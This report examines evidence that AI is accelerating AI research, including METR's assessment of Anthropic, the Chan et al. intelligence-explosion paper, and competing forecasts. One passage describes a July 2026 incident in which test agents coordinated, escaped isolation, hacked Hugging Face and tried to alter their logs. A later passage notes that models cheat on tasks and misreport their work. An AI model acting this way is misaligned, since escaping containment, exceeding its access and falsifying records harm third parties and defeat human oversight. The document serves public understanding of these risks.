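Anthropic also measures how much of its own research and development AI can do with only high-level supervision, in which a person sets the aim and reviews the outcome but does not direct each step. The share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, so about three quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement. Chan and colleagues take these figures from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a Chinese news article, adds that over 90% of the work involved at least fairly close collaboration between people and AI.

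OpenAI reported that its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Neither company's figure shows how much sooner the next model will be ready. An agent can spend three days on an experiment nobody needed, and a person supervising many agents can become the bottleneck.

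METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

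The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals'.

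METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. There was no comparison group, since nobody could observe the same company over the same months without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and AI may have helped much less with the harder task of choosing which research to do.

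METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. That may well be true, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

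### What companies report about themselves

Almost all these measurements come from the companies they describe. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic described a large gain in research speed from AI, but one that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

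The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has crossed it. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its November filing to investors.

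A company has reasons both to overstate and to understate such figures. Fast progress attracts investors and customers, while announcing that it has passed a danger threshold brings extra obligations. Staff may also misjudge their own gains. In a review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

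### The September 2026 paper

Many of these figures come from a paper that twenty-two researchers published on 28 September 2026. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

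Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic speed-up of AI progress, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Their definition requires only a change of pace, which people could in principle observe as it happened, whereas Good's required machines far beyond any human. The paper concentrates on software improvements, the feedback loop with the shortest delay.

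The main calculation uses a ratio, *r*, between how much extra researchers help and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research would keep accelerating, at least for a while. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

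The paper acknowledges how uncertain this is. The 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1, to 0.7 and 0.4, where progress would fade instead of accelerating. The data also come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. One of the averaged inputs gives a reason to suspect this, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work.

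The ratio *r* doesn't determine the speed either. If extra researchers helped half as much as the paper assumes, and ideas got harder to find half as quickly, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

Chan and colleagues discuss other obstacles too. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Text from the internet may run short after 2028. A few tasks that AI cannot do might hold up all the rest, and training runs take months. The paper concludes that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

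The paper forecasts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some extrapolations, which the paper calls tentative, show AI completing research projects that take people several months by mid-2028. Suppose that in September 2026 a model could complete tasks that take a person one working day. If that length doubled every three months, it would reach 128 working days, or about six months of work, 21 months later. If it doubled every seven months, as it did before 2024, it would reach only eight days. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the faster trend, which is about two years old, continues.

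Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, as nuclear inspectors do at power stations. They also want governments to prepare ways to slow development, such as setting safety conditions for continuing it, limiting how far abilities may rise within a given period, and pausing particular work in data centres. They warn that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. They also want emergency plans for a loss of control, mass unemployment or international conflict, because there would be no time to write them once an intelligence explosion had begun.

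### How the argument has changed since the 2000s

The central mechanism has survived almost unchanged. The result still depends on whether each improvement leads to enough others, as in Yudkowsky's row of dominoes. The new paper includes rough measurements and sets out conditions under which the process would fail.

Self-improvement now involves a company with thousands of staff and enormous computers, rather than one program rewriting itself. This makes secrecy harder than the early scenarios assumed, but still possible, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. It also fits Hanson's expectation in the 2008 debate that the industry would have many competitors. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by only four months. But Ord pointed out that if progress became ten times faster, a four-month gap would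 amount to years of progress at the current pace. Yudkowsky's picture of one project far ahead of the rest would then be much more realistic.

An AI's goals matter less in the new argument. The Institute saw an AI with the wrong goals as the main danger and Friendly AI as the main remedy. In the 2026 paper, loss of control is one of three dangers, with human extinction as the extreme case. The other two are that society could not adapt in time and that a state or company might use its lead to escape all checks on its power. Bostrom described a danger similar to the last one in 2002, in which a small group imposes its values through the first superintelligence.

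Writers in the 2000s had no real incident to discuss, but there is now one. In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on computer security tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident didn't involve self-improvement, and the agents had been given a hacking task. But it shows that agents can cooperate to get out of a confined test, which makes the early warnings about containment harder to dismiss as science fiction.

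### Has a sudden rise begun?

So far the rise has been fast, but not sudden in the way early writers feared. People have watched it for years, and governments have had time to respond, whether or not they have used it well. The doubling of research speed that METR found at Anthropic could be a one-time gain or the first of several. Ten years of progress at the old speed would take five years if research stayed at twice that speed, and two and a half if the speed doubled again every year.

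METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Some people who had expected a fairly gradual takeoff have changed their minds, including Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by November Christiano thought that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. His change of view carries some weight because it went against his earlier position, but it is still a forecast.

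Others, including the futurist Ramez Naam in his guest essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), see no explosion in the evidence. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts could not agree whether progress would accelerate or level off. Some observers regard AI's part in research as a step towards full automation, while others see an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers have always used. Participants in the workshop also concluded that new data might not settle the matter, since each side could fit the early stages to its own view. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, took a middle position. It found good evidence that AI is automating AI research, but concluded that how far this will speed up progress is much less well understood.

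People still choose the problems, divide up the computing power and decide which results to trust. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, so someone has to check them. As AI takes over the routine parts, these decisions could come to limit how fast the research moves.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) simulates AI research as a collection of tasks, with computing power and human labour held fixed. Under these conditions, progress can keep accelerating only if AIs take over more of the tasks fast enough and also improve fast enough at getting more done with the same computing power on the tasks they already do. Recent data suggest that AIs are probably taking over tasks fast enough, but that their efficiency gains are borderline. An intelligence explosion occurred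 in 49% of the simulations.

Nearly half of the uncertainty in that result came from the rate at which models become more efficient to run. The companies that build the leading models are best placed to measure this rate, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require those companies to report it.
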